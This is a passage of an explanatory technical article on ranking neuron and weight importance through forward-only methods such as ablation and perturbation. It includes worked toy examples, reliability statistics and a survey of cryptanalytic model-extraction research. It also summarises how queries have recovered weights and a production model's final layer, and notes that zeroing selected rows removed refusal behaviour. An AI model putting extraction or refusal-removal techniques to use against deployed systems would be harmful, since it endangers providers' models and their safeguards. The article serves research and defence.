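# Estimating neuron and parameter importance from inputs and outputs alone, and how reliable the rankings are

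## What it means for a neuron or weight to be important

Importance scores rank the parts of a trained neural network by how much the network's behaviour depends on them. Engineers use the rankings to shrink models, and researchers use them to find the parts behind a particular behaviour. The best-known scores use gradients, which require a backward pass through the network. Other methods use only forward passes. They switch parts off, perturb them at random, or combine recorded activations with the network's weights. These methods usually need less memory and run on more kinds of hardware, but how reliable their rankings are is a separate and fairly messy question.

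### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a non-linear function to the sum, according to Stanford University's slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*. The resulting number is the neuron's activation.

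Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three neurons:

- A = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ + 1)
- B = max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1)
- C = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The activations of neurons A, B and C combine into a score, z = A − B + 1.5C. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the score into the probability that the next word of a sentence is "rain" rather than "sun".

When the input is (1, 2), A outputs 2, B outputs 1 and C outputs 0, so z = 1 and p = 0.73. This run from input to output is called a forward pass. If "rain" was the right word, the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was, is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. On a second input, (2, 0), where "rain" is right again, the activations are 0, 1 and 2, p rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The average loss is 0.22. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 1.25 (Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the general formula). A perfect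 model would have a perplexity of 1, and one that always gave the two words equal probability would have a perplexity of 2.

The gradient, or slope, of the loss is how fast the loss changes as one number inside the network changes. Software computes all of these slopes at once by working backwards from the loss. On the first input, raising A's activation a little lowers the loss at a rate of 0.27 per unit. Based on that slope, cutting A from 2 to 0 should raise the loss by 0.54. It actually raises the loss by 1.00, because the loss is a curve and the slope describes it only at A's current activation.

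Language models have the same parts in far larger numbers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean a hidden unit of a feed-forward block, the part of each layer that handles one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each neuron has incoming and outgoing weights, and its activation scales what the outgoing weights add to the model's running state.

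### Importance as a counterfactual

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson) defines a component's importance as the loss of the model without the component minus the loss of the intact model. Importance in this sense is how much worse the model would do if a unit were changed in a particular way. It depends on the unit, the change, the inputs and the measure of performance, so a ranking means little until all four are specified.

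The toy network shows how much depends on each. The table gives the damage (the rise in loss) from changing one neuron. A negative number means the loss fell.

| Neuron | Set to 0, input (1, 2) | Set to 0, input (2, 0) | Set to 0, average | Set to its own mean, average | Right answers lost when set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1 of 2 |
| B | −0.19 | −0.08 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
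| C | 0 | 1.19 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 1 of 2 |

A matters only on the first input, and C only on the second. Averaged over both inputs, C ranks higher if we set each neuron to zero, but A ranks higher if we replace each neuron with its own mean. They tie if we count correct answers instead of measuring loss. Importance also depends on whether we delete whole neurons or single weights. Deleting A's incoming weight from x₂ does as much damage as deleting all of A, while deleting its weight from x₁ lowers the average loss by 0.13.

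These effects also appear in larger networks. Li and Janson removed attention heads and feed-forward blocks from GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences where the model has to supply the right person's name. They compared the resulting importance rankings with a reference ranking based on the damage from swapping in activations from the same sentence with different names. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means unrelated, the ranking from zeroing components scored only 0.59 against the reference. The ranking from replacing each component with the constant that did the least damage scored 0.91.

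The choice of inputs and measure can matter even more. In *Everybody Prune Now*, Kolawole, Dery and colleagues (2024) removed about a third of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, choosing what to cut by how well the remaining model predicted ordinary web text. After some retraining on web text, its average on multiple-choice tests had dropped from 62.6 to 52.7, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 54.8 to 6.4. Adding 8,000 mathematics problems to the retraining raised the GSM8K score only to 27.7. The ranking may have been reasonable for predicting web text, but it was not based on performance in arithmetic.

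*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) gives a fully specified example of measuring importance, removing each neuron in turn and recording accuracy on a separate test set. It then tests whether the neurons with large weights are the important ones.

### Three meanings of "inputs and outputs"

People describe many gradient-free methods as needing only inputs and outputs, but this phrase covers three quite different levels of access. The usual security terms do not distinguish them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts a view of inner activations as "grey-box" access, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives the same label to a company that holds logs and prompts but no model internals. It is therefore safer to describe each method by what a person must be able to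 do to use it.

**Querying the whole model.** Anyone who uses a chatbot can send text in and read text out. Individual neurons appear nowhere in such data.

Someone who can read a model's weights and record the inputs and outputs of every layer can compute proxy scores for importance without removing anything. *NEAT* (2025) lists several as baselines: the length of a neuron's outgoing weight vector, which can be computed without data, the size of its activation, and the product of the two. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) argues for the product because it reflects both whether a neuron fires and how far it can influence later layers, while activation or outgoing weights alone reflect only one of these.

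Some methods measure importance by running the model with units altered. The person using them must be able to overwrite weights or activations, but needs to observe only the final output. These methods include switching a unit off (ablation), making small random changes, and swapping activations between prompts. *NEAT* also includes one such score, the change in the log-probability of the model's top word when a neuron is removed.

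Recording takes little compute because one pass over the data yields scores for every unit, but it doesn't test what removing a unit would do. Altering units does test this, but each alteration needs its own run. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, count 1,376,256 removable rows in the weight matrices of LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each row produces one output number of a layer, so rows are a broader category than neurons. Removing them one at a time would take 1,376,256 passes over the calibration set, the sample of inputs used to compute the scores.

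### Why do without gradients

Someone who can overwrite a model's weights can usually compute gradients too, and a backward pass estimates the importance of every unit at once. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a gradient score for this reason, treating it as a first-order approximation to the effect of zeroing each neuron. The reasons for avoiding gradients are mostly practical, and some have weakened.

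The usual reason to avoid backpropagation is memory. A backward pass reuses activations from the forward pass, so the machine has to store them, whereas in ordinary use it can discard them layer by layer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning with backpropagation took up to twelve times the memory of inference, though this includes data that the training algorithm stores and scoring does not need. For pruning LLaMA-2-7B, Kolawole and colleagues list 20 GB for their forward-only method and 80 to 640 GB for four gradient-based ones. The larger figures match the total capacity of the graphics cards used, so they are probably upper bounds. However, *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (Song and Tang, 2025) reports running backpropagation on models of up to 4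 billion parameters in under 1 GB on an iPhone.

Some hardware does not support the backward pass. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *MobiEdit* that neural processing units, the chips phones use to run networks efficiently, support training operations badly or not at all. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, have since used the chip for the backward step that needs the most computation, reusing weights already loaded for inference, and run the rest on the phone's main processor. Low precision remains a problem, as storing the weights in 4 bits destroyed the gradient in their tests on a 4-billion-parameter model. Forward runs fit more easily into existing systems. Li and Ding (2026), in *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, ran the evaluations for forward-only training through an ordinary inference engine, and a full step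 on a 14-billion-parameter model took 1.16% longer than the matching inference.

The last reason, which applies on any hardware, is that many measures people care about have no useful slope. In the toy network, shrinking A from 2 to 1.5 on the first input leaves the answer right, so accuracy doesn't change until A falls to 1. A forward pass can still score accuracy, or anything else computed from the output.

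### What the rankings are for

Pruning permanently removes the lowest-ranked units, while research on model behaviour studies the highest-ranked ones. For example, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) replaces each candidate neuron's activation with its activation on an altered prompt, measures the effect on the answer, and treats the 200 highest-ranked neurons in each layer as the ones responsible for arithmetic.

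Protection against hardware faults also starts with the most important parts of a network. Memory errors flip bits in stored weights, and shielding every weight takes a lot of resources. *SANAI* (2026) flips random bits in one layer at a time, records the average drop in accuracy, and protects the most fragile layers first. In the networks it covers, a few early or narrow layers are fragile but hold few weights, so protecting them takes few resources. For single weights, *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) finds that shielding the most critical 5% almost restores the accuracy of one version of a small language model with one-bit weights, at a bit error rate of 0.1. This is a best case because it assumes that hardware can shield weights scattered anywhere in a matrix.

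An importance score can be accurate at only one end of the ranking. For example, a method that reliably finds the few critical weights may be useless for identifying the million that are safe to delete.

### Three questions about reliability

We can check whether a ranking repeats on fresh inputs, whether different methods agree on it, and whether it predicts damage. Papers often report only one of these checks and leave readers to assume the ranking would pass the others. Each check compares two orderings, usually with Spearman's rank correlation. For n units, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a unit's two ranks. With five neurons, this is 1 − Σd²/20.

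| Neuron | Rank, first half of inputs | Rank, second half | Rank by another method | Rank by measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| W | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The squared rank differences between the two halves of the inputs add up to 4, which gives a split-half agreement of 0.8. The first ranking's correlation with the other method's ranking is 0.6. Its squared differences from the ranking by measured damage add up to 26, which gives a correlation of −0.3. The ranking is therefore repeatable and has some support from a second method, but it is slightly negatively correlated with measured damage.

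Split-half checks are common in brain imaging. *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction* (2026) divides each of 132 people's scans into odd and even time points and recomputes the scores on each half, then applies a stricter test using separate scans of the same person. A similar test for language models would compare scores from different kinds of text, such as Wikipedia and code, because two halves of the same Wikipedia sample cannot show whether the scores hold on code.

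Agreement between methods is harder to interpret, because methods can share a mistake. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), which concerns models of brain recordings, treats a high average rank correlation across all pairs of methods as a sign of robustness, which seems too generous. Eswar and colleagues found that, in the attention layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B, three simple scores built from weights and activations picked largely the same rows, but all three were poor guides to which rows the model could do without. Disagreement doesn't prove that a method has failed, either. Two methods that work backwards from the output shared only 3 to 6% of their top-ranked rows for refusing harmful requests, yet zeroing either set made the models refuse.

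The same audit shows that a highly repeatable ranking can still give low ranks to rows the model needs. Ranking rows by mean activation gave nearly the same order from 8 text samples as from 128, with a correlation of 0.994. But when Eswar and colleagues zeroed the 30% of rows that this score ranked lowest, perplexity rose to about 140,000. A gradient-based score had a lower correlation, 0.965, but zeroing its lowest-ranked 30% gave a perplexity of 98, which still indicates a badly damaged model.

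A definition of importance as damage must also specify how many units are removed at once. Eswar and colleagues removed hundreds of thousands of rows together. *Shannon observables* (2025) removed single neurons from small digit classifiers with three hidden layers of five neurons each. None of five standard measures correlated significantly with the damage in every layer, but the paper's own information-based score did, with correlations from 0.47 to 0.83. A score that predicts the damage from removing single neurons could still fail when many are removed together, because the damage from removing two neurons may not equal the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

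## What the whole model's inputs and outputs can and cannot reveal

A model's inputs and outputs generally can't reveal which of its neurons matter, however many queries are made, because two networks can produce the same output for every input and yet depend on their neurons in very different ways.

### Three networks that compute the same thing

Different networks with a single input x can compute the same output, 2·relu(x). The function relu(x) = max(0, x), short for "rectified linear unit", is the one that neurons A, B and C apply in the earlier toy network, and a network of such neurons is a ReLU network. One neuron with an outgoing weight of 2 computes 2·relu(x), and so do two identical neurons with outgoing weights of 1 and 1, or of 3 and −1.

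| Network | Outgoing weights | Output at x = 1 | Output after removing one neuron | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Twin | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1, whichever neuron goes | 1 |
| Opposed | 3 and −1 | 2 | −1 without the 3, or 3 without the −1 | 3 or 1 |

Trying other inputs doesn't help, because each error is the figure in the table multiplied by x when x is positive, and 0 when x is negative. Knowing the architecture doesn't help either, since Twin and Opposed both have two neurons. The outputs determine only that the weights add up to 2, so the weights could just as well be 101 and −99, or 2 and 0. Removing a neuron can therefore do any amount of damage, or none, in networks that behave identically.

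### The symmetries behind the example

A symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its function intact. The simplest is swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that a layer of d neurons has d! possible orders. Importance scores move with the neurons, so the only harm from reordering is that a label such as "neuron 2" is meaningless to someone who sees only inputs and outputs.

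ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry. For any positive c, relu(cz) = c·relu(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and its outgoing weights by 1/c doesn't change the network's output. For example, the neuron in Single could instead compute relu(10x) with an outgoing weight of 0.2. Its activation would be ten times larger, but zeroing it would still cause an error of 2 at x = 1. Scaling doesn't change the error caused by removing a neuron, but it does change some proxy scores.

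The trouble arises because anyone can split a neuron into several copies of itself and divide its outgoing weight among them in any proportions, including negative ones. Splitting the neuron in Single this way produces Twin or Opposed.

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports a proof that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have only the reordering and scaling symmetries, unless two neurons switch on and off at exactly the same boundary. Copies of a neuron share a boundary, and so do neurons that face opposite ways. Opposite-facing neurons can be impossible to detect from the output. For example, relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, a straight line with no sign of either neuron. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) mentions such degenerate cases, in which a group of neurons merges into one linear function.

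An exact tie would be a coincidence in a trained network, but a near tie causes almost the same problem. Suppose the neuron with weight −1 in Opposed switches on at x = 0.001 instead of 0. The output now differs from 2·relu(x) by at most 0.001 on any input, yet removing the neuron with weight 3 still causes an error of 3 at x = 1. A copy can therefore match a model's outputs very closely and still have the wrong neuron importances. How much this matters in practice depends on how much redundancy trained networks contain, which is an empirical question.

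Deeper networks have further symmetries that are harder to spot. For example, a neuron in the second hidden layer might compute relu(relu(−x) − w·relu(x)). This equals relu(−x) for every w ≥ 0, because w is multiplied by a nonzero value only when x is positive, and the neuron then outputs 0 anyway. Queries therefore cannot distinguish a weight of 0.001 from one of 1,000. Rolnick and Körding (2019) point out this kind of ambiguity in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* and note that networks with extra symmetries make up a non-negligible share of all possible weight settings. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that networks without them do too. No general description of the symmetries of ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer was known as of May 2026, according to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*.

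Defining importance on the smallest network that computes the function, which here is Single, would not measure the effect of pruning Opposed. Pruning Opposed means removing one of its own neurons, and neither removal does damage of 2. The problem remains even when the smallest network is unique. Sussmann gave conditions that guarantee uniqueness in 1992 for an older type of network with S-shaped activation functions, according to *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026).

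### When queries can recover the weights

Without the extra symmetries, a ReLU network's outputs can give its neurons away. The output consists of flat pieces, and its slope changes only where some neuron switches on or off. For the earlier toy network, anyone who sees the probability p can compute z = ln(p/(1 − p)). A plot of z against x₁ and x₂ would show creases along three straight lines:

- −x₁ + x₂ + 1 = 0, where A switches
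- x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 = 0, where B switches
- x₁ − x₂ = 0, where C switches

The position of a crease gives the neuron's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor. The change in slope across the crease gives the product of the incoming and outgoing weights, and the slopes of the linear pieces show which side of each crease is active. Only the neurons' order and scaling remain unknown, and neither affects how much removing a neuron raises the loss. Zeroing A in the recovered copy on the input (1, 2) would raise the loss by 1.00, as in the original.

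In deeper networks, the crease of a later neuron bends where it crosses the crease of an earlier one, by an amount that depends on the weight between them. Rolnick and Körding proved that this is enough to recover the architecture and the weights, up to order and scaling, if the creases of every two connected neurons cross somewhere (with some exceptional networks excluded). In small experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks whose first layer had ten neurons. In the second layer, they sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights because the two neurons' creases did not meet.

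In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated model extraction as codebreaking, with the weights as the secret key. They recovered a digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons and about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using roughly 3 million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ on any input. Their networks with two or three hidden layers had at most 4,020 parameters.

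These results rest on strong assumptions. The person querying must know the architecture, be able to submit any list of real numbers as input, and receive the raw output rather than a label. The network must use ReLU, and it must run in 64-bit arithmetic because the method measures tiny differences between outputs. On their slides, Carlini and colleagues say that queries can reveal the hidden parameters, but they qualify this in a long footnote that also excludes networks deliberately built to be hard to recover.

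Researchers have since chipped away at several of these conditions, though mostly one at a time.

For years, extraction methods stalled around the third layer. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, found that this was partly because the methods mistook creases from deeper layers for creases from the layer under attack. In other cases, the measurements did not contain enough independent equations to determine the weights. After fixing both problems, they recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, though each layer had only eight neurons. The copies matched the originals to within 0.036% on 73% of the input space, which offers no assurance about a neuron that matters only in the other 27%.

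Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed the need to know the architecture. They guess the width of each layer, increase the guess one neuron at a time, and look for patterns that show when it is right. This worked on every network they tested, including a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, which took about 8 million queries and 44 minutes with the faster of their two methods. Part of the theory assumes that no neuron in the last hidden layer is permanently off. Such neurons don't harm the ranking, since zeroing them does no damage. Copies can harm it, because a method given Opposed would find one crease and could only return Single, with an importance of 2 that belongs to neither real neuron.

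The 2020 paper described ReLU as its only fundamental assumption, but *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) extended recovery to smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which are common in language models. These functions are almost straight outside a narrow curved region, and the curvature there serves the same purpose as ReLU's sharp crease.

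Progress is slower when the model returns only its predicted label. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) tests its method on a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 64 neurons. The method recovered the incoming weights, up to scale and sign, for the first two layers and for 26 neurons in the third. Without the sign, one cannot tell which side of its crease a neuron is active on, so the recovered weights are not yet enough to compute the damage from removing it.

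### Language models behind an interface

Very little of this carries over to a commercial chatbot. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Language models take tokens as input, so nobody can change an input by a tiny amount. They contain attention and normalisation steps that the ReLU methods cannot handle, they are orders of magnitude larger than any network recovered so far, and their interfaces return outputs with limited precision.

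Carlini and colleagues did recover the last layer, which turns the model's final internal state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The state has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so the lists of scores can vary in only as many independent ways as the state has dimensions. Counting those ways reveals the number of dimensions, called the model's width. For under $20, they obtained the widths and last-layer weights of two older OpenAI models, ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048). They also recovered the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which they did not publish, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

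None of this yields a neuron ranking. The recovered matrix is correct only up to an unknown linear mixing of the state's dimensions, so it doesn't reveal even a single coordinate of the state, let alone the feed-forward neurons in earlier layers. The paper reports no obvious way to go further than one layer.

The paper's test on GPT-2 small also shows that queries reveal how many dimensions a model uses, which can be fewer than it has. The model has a width of 768, but the method returned 757 because the model in effect uses only that many dimensions. As a possible defence, the paper suggests that a provider could make a model appear wider by padding its last layer with extra dimensions that barely affect the predictions. It shows that this can make GPT-2 small appear to have a width of 1,024.

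Shi and Fu (2026) recovered weights for individual neurons, but they needed access to the model's internals. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, they took feed-forward blocks out of small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and queried each block directly. In high-precision tests on six layers of a Qwen model, each with 3,072 neurons, the recovered weights reproduced the tested part of the block's output with a median error below 0.001%. Some layers took about 28 million queries. In four tests at the lower precisions that deployed models tend to use, median errors ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and no test recovered every stored weight exactly.

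These blocks also have a scaling symmetry, in a slightly different form. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a smooth function, and multiplies the result by the other. Multiplying the weights of the second sum by any non-zero number and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by the same number leaves the block's output unchanged. Shi and Fu therefore have to choose a scale for every neuron they recover.

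In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) recovered the directions of neurons' incoming weights in small image classifiers, again with direct access to the block. The average alignment with the true directions was 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, where 1 is a perfect match. After they fitted the remaining weights, the classifiers with substitute blocks agreed with the originals on more than 92% of images. This agreement is weak evidence about the neurons because, as Hasan and Vassilev stress, networks can behave alike while having very different weights. The alignment scores are much better evidence, but computing them required the true weights.

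Someone who can feed arbitrary numbers into a single block already has internal access that no chatbot user has. Working out a block's responses from the model's final outputs would remove the need for that access, but Shi and Fu describe this step as unsolved. Ranking a language model's neurons therefore still requires internal access. For a small network, a recovered copy can be used instead, as long as the original has no hidden duplicates.

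### Importance of inputs

Queries alone are enough to measure the importance of inputs. Changing x from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 2 in Single, Twin and Opposed. In the earlier toy network, changing x₁ from 1 to 0 on the input (1, 2) cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.05, and any other network that computes the same function would give the same figures. The measured importance depends on the replacement value, as it does for neurons. Changing x₁ to 3 instead of 0 raises the loss to 1.70. With a chatbot, one can delete a word from the prompt and compare the answers.

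## Switching off one neuron and measuring the damage

The most direct way to measure how much a model depends on a neuron is to switch the neuron off and see how much worse the model does. This requires no gradients and no theory of what the neuron is for, but the experimenter has to define "off" and run a large number of forward passes.

### The procedure and its cost

1. Run the intact model on the calibration set and record the loss on every token.
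2. Choose a neuron and replace its activation with some other value on every token.
3. Run the model again on the same tokens and record the losses.
4. Subtract the first losses from the second, token by token, and average the differences.
5. Restore the neuron and go back to step 2 with the next one.

Both runs use the same tokens because the loss varies far more between tokens than between the intact and altered models. Subtracting one run's loss from the other's cancels most of the variation between tokens.

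A model with 28 layers of 8,960 feed-forward neurons has 250,880 neurons in total, which is typical of a small language model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports between 229,376 and 350,208 in five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Scoring every neuron takes one pass over the calibration set with the model intact and 250,880 passes with one neuron altered in each. If the set holds 128 texts of 2,048 tokens, that means processing about 66 billion tokens, which takes more than a week at 100,000 tokens a second. Changing a neuron doesn't affect earlier layers, so storing their activations and restarting from the neuron's own layer saves about half the work. The job still takes days, which is why ablation is used more often to check faster scoring methods than as the everyday method.

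### What to put in the neuron's place

A neuron that is "off" still has to output something, and each choice counts a different thing as damage.

Setting a neuron's output to zero is the simplest way to switch it off, and it has the same effect as pruning the neuron. But if a neuron outputs about 5 on every input, zeroing it may badly damage the model even though it carries almost no information about the input, because later layers were trained with that 5 present. Zero ablation therefore measures the loss of a neuron's usual level as well as the loss of its information.

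Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean over a dataset keeps the average level and removes only the variation. But the mean may be a value the neuron never produces. For example, if a neuron outputs 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half, its mean is 5.

Resampling avoids this by replacing the neuron's activation with its activation on another input, so the value is always one the neuron actually produces. But that value may carry information that is false for the current input. Later layers then use the false information, and the measured damage includes the errors that result.

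*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposes peak ablation, which instead replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. To find this value, they sort the neuron's activations into narrow bins and take the centre of the fullest bin. The idea is that a neuron has a resting value when nothing relevant is in the input, and that moving it away from that value adds noise on top of the lost information.

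Li and Janson draw a similar line between deletion, the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, the harm that the replacement value does by misinforming later layers. Their optimal ablation keeps the second part small by searching for the constant a* that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the neuron fixed at a, intact model)

L measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's. No replacement chosen without looking at the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement is a random choice among constants, and its average damage can't be lower than that of the best one.

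Li and Janson find the constants by gradient descent. But a single neuron's constant is one number, so trying ten values with forward passes alone would give a decent approximation, using ten times as much compute as trying one.

Neuron A in the earlier toy network, which outputs 2 on the first input and 0 on the second, shows how much the choice matters. The last column of the table gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

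| Replacement | Value given to A | Rise in loss | Change in predictions (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Value from a randomly chosen input | 2 or 0 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Optimal constant | 1.57 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

With only two inputs, neither activation is more common, so peak ablation has no entry. The table also shows why it makes sense to define the optimal constant by the model's own predictions. "Rain" is the right answer on both inputs, and a higher A always makes "rain" more likely. Choosing the constant that minimizes loss on the right answers would therefore push A towards infinity, and the ablated network would have a lower loss than the intact one.

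### How far the results differ

The measured damage also varies a lot between methods in real models. In Li and Janson's test on GPT-2-small, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zeroing for the median component, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute most of the damage measured by the older methods to spoofing.

The ablation methods differ less in how they rank components than in the size of the effects they measure. Against the earlier reference ranking, zeroing scored 0.59, mean ablation and resampling both scored 0.83, and the optimal constant scored 0.91. Mean ablation therefore achieves most of the optimal constant's improvement over zeroing without any search. These components are much larger than single neurons, which may not behave the same way.

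Pochinkov and colleagues did work with single numbers, but took them from attention heads, before each head's output weights were applied. They removed random groups of these numbers and measured how often the model still predicted the right next token. The results with half of the numbers removed were as follows:

| Replacement | OPT-1.3B accuracy | Mistral 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 55.1% | 60.1% |
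| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Resampling (three versions) | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% |

Most of these activations cluster around zero, so the first three replacements are often nearly equal. Resampling looks much worse here partly because Pochinkov and colleagues took the values from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which are less typical inputs than sentences from the dataset. Peak ablation isn't always the best method. In an image model, its results were indistinguishable from those of zero and mean ablation. In RoBERTa, an older text model, with 90% of the neurons removed, accuracy was 11.2% with zero ablation and 6.4% with peak ablation.

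Li and Subramani's paper comes closest to comparing the two methods directly on feed-forward neurons. For each of six tasks, they built a "circuit" from the neurons that a gradient-based score ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the task's examples. They then measured how much accuracy dropped on every task when they replaced the activations of each circuit's neurons with zeros, and again when they replaced them with means. Over 180 combinations of model, circuit and task, the drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.86 for circuits from one gradient-based score and 0.80 for circuits from another. Raising the threshold from half of the examples to 75% or 85% increased the correlations to between 0.91 and 0.98. These stricter circuits are much smaller, so part of the increase may come from removals that did little harm under either method.

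A correlation of 0.80 is reassuring about whether a circuit matters at all, but it provides little evidence about the order of individual neurons. Li and Subramani removed neurons in large groups (about 2,200 at a time on average in one of the models) and correlated the sizes of the drops rather than ranks. Differences between zeroing and averaging that move individual neurons up or down the ranking could easily cancel out in a group of that size.

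The replacement value should match the change someone plans to make. Zeroing a neuron measures the effect of simply deleting it. But an engineer can also delete a neuron and keep a constant output in its place, by multiplying that constant by the neuron's outgoing weights and adding the resulting vector to the layer's output as a bias. Mean or optimal ablation is the better guide in that case.

### Change in output and rise in loss

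The two right-hand columns in neuron A's table measure different things, and they can differ by more than they did for A. Zeroing neuron B changes the toy network's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.06 but lowers the loss by 0.13, so B clearly affects the predictions and makes them worse on these inputs.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) defines a weight's effectiveness as the size of its effect on the model's output. It defines helpfulness as the rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

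In the simplest case, a weight adds c to the score of one candidate token, to which the model gives probability p. The weight's effectiveness, which approximates the KL divergence caused by removing it, is the average of ½c²p(1 − p). Removing the weight changes the loss by ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−c))), plus c when the candidate is the correct next token.

Suppose c is 2 and p is 0.01. The effectiveness is then 0.020 whatever the right answers are. Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.0087 if the candidate is never right, but raises it by 0.011 if the candidate is right 1% of the time. Telling which case applies requires real text, not just the output.

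The study gives an example of the harmful kind. In a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" pushes the model toward predicting "utions" next, which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN", because other parts of the model outweigh it. Any influence it does have makes the prediction worse.

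These connections are "virtual weights", products of the model's matrices that link one interpretable unit directly to another. There are about 331 million of them, and nobody can delete one by editing a single stored parameter. With that caveat, the pattern is informative:

- Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.
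- In every family of weights, the most effective helpful weight outranked all the harmful ones by a factor of ten or more.
- Helpful and harmful weights were thoroughly mixed in the middle of the ranking.
- In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of all weights would hold 90% of the total.

Ranking by effectiveness is therefore a decent way to find the weights that matter most, at least in this tiny model, but a poor way to decide whether a middling weight helps or harms. Effectiveness also takes much less compute to measure. The researchers scored all the virtual weights together in one sweep through about 537 million tokens, using only forward passes. For weights that feed into the model's interior, helpfulness takes so much compute that they measured only samples.

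Ablating neurons involves the same choice between KL divergence and loss. KL divergence can be computed without knowing the correct tokens, and it can't be negative, so a neuron that helps on half the tokens and hurts on the other half scores high. The same neuron scores near zero on the average rise in loss, because the effects cancel. Loss is the relevant measure for making a model smaller without making it worse, while KL divergence is relevant if the smaller model should behave exactly like the original.

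### Self-repair

When a unit is ablated, later parts of the network often compensate within the same forward pass for some of what it did. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect* by removing one attention layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts.

The comparison used two measures, both based on the score the model gives its top answer. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds to that score with everything else held at its normal value. The total effect, which ablation measures, is how much the score changes when the rest of the network can change too. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be larger because removing a layer could also break the layers that rely on it. In the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the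 lost score.

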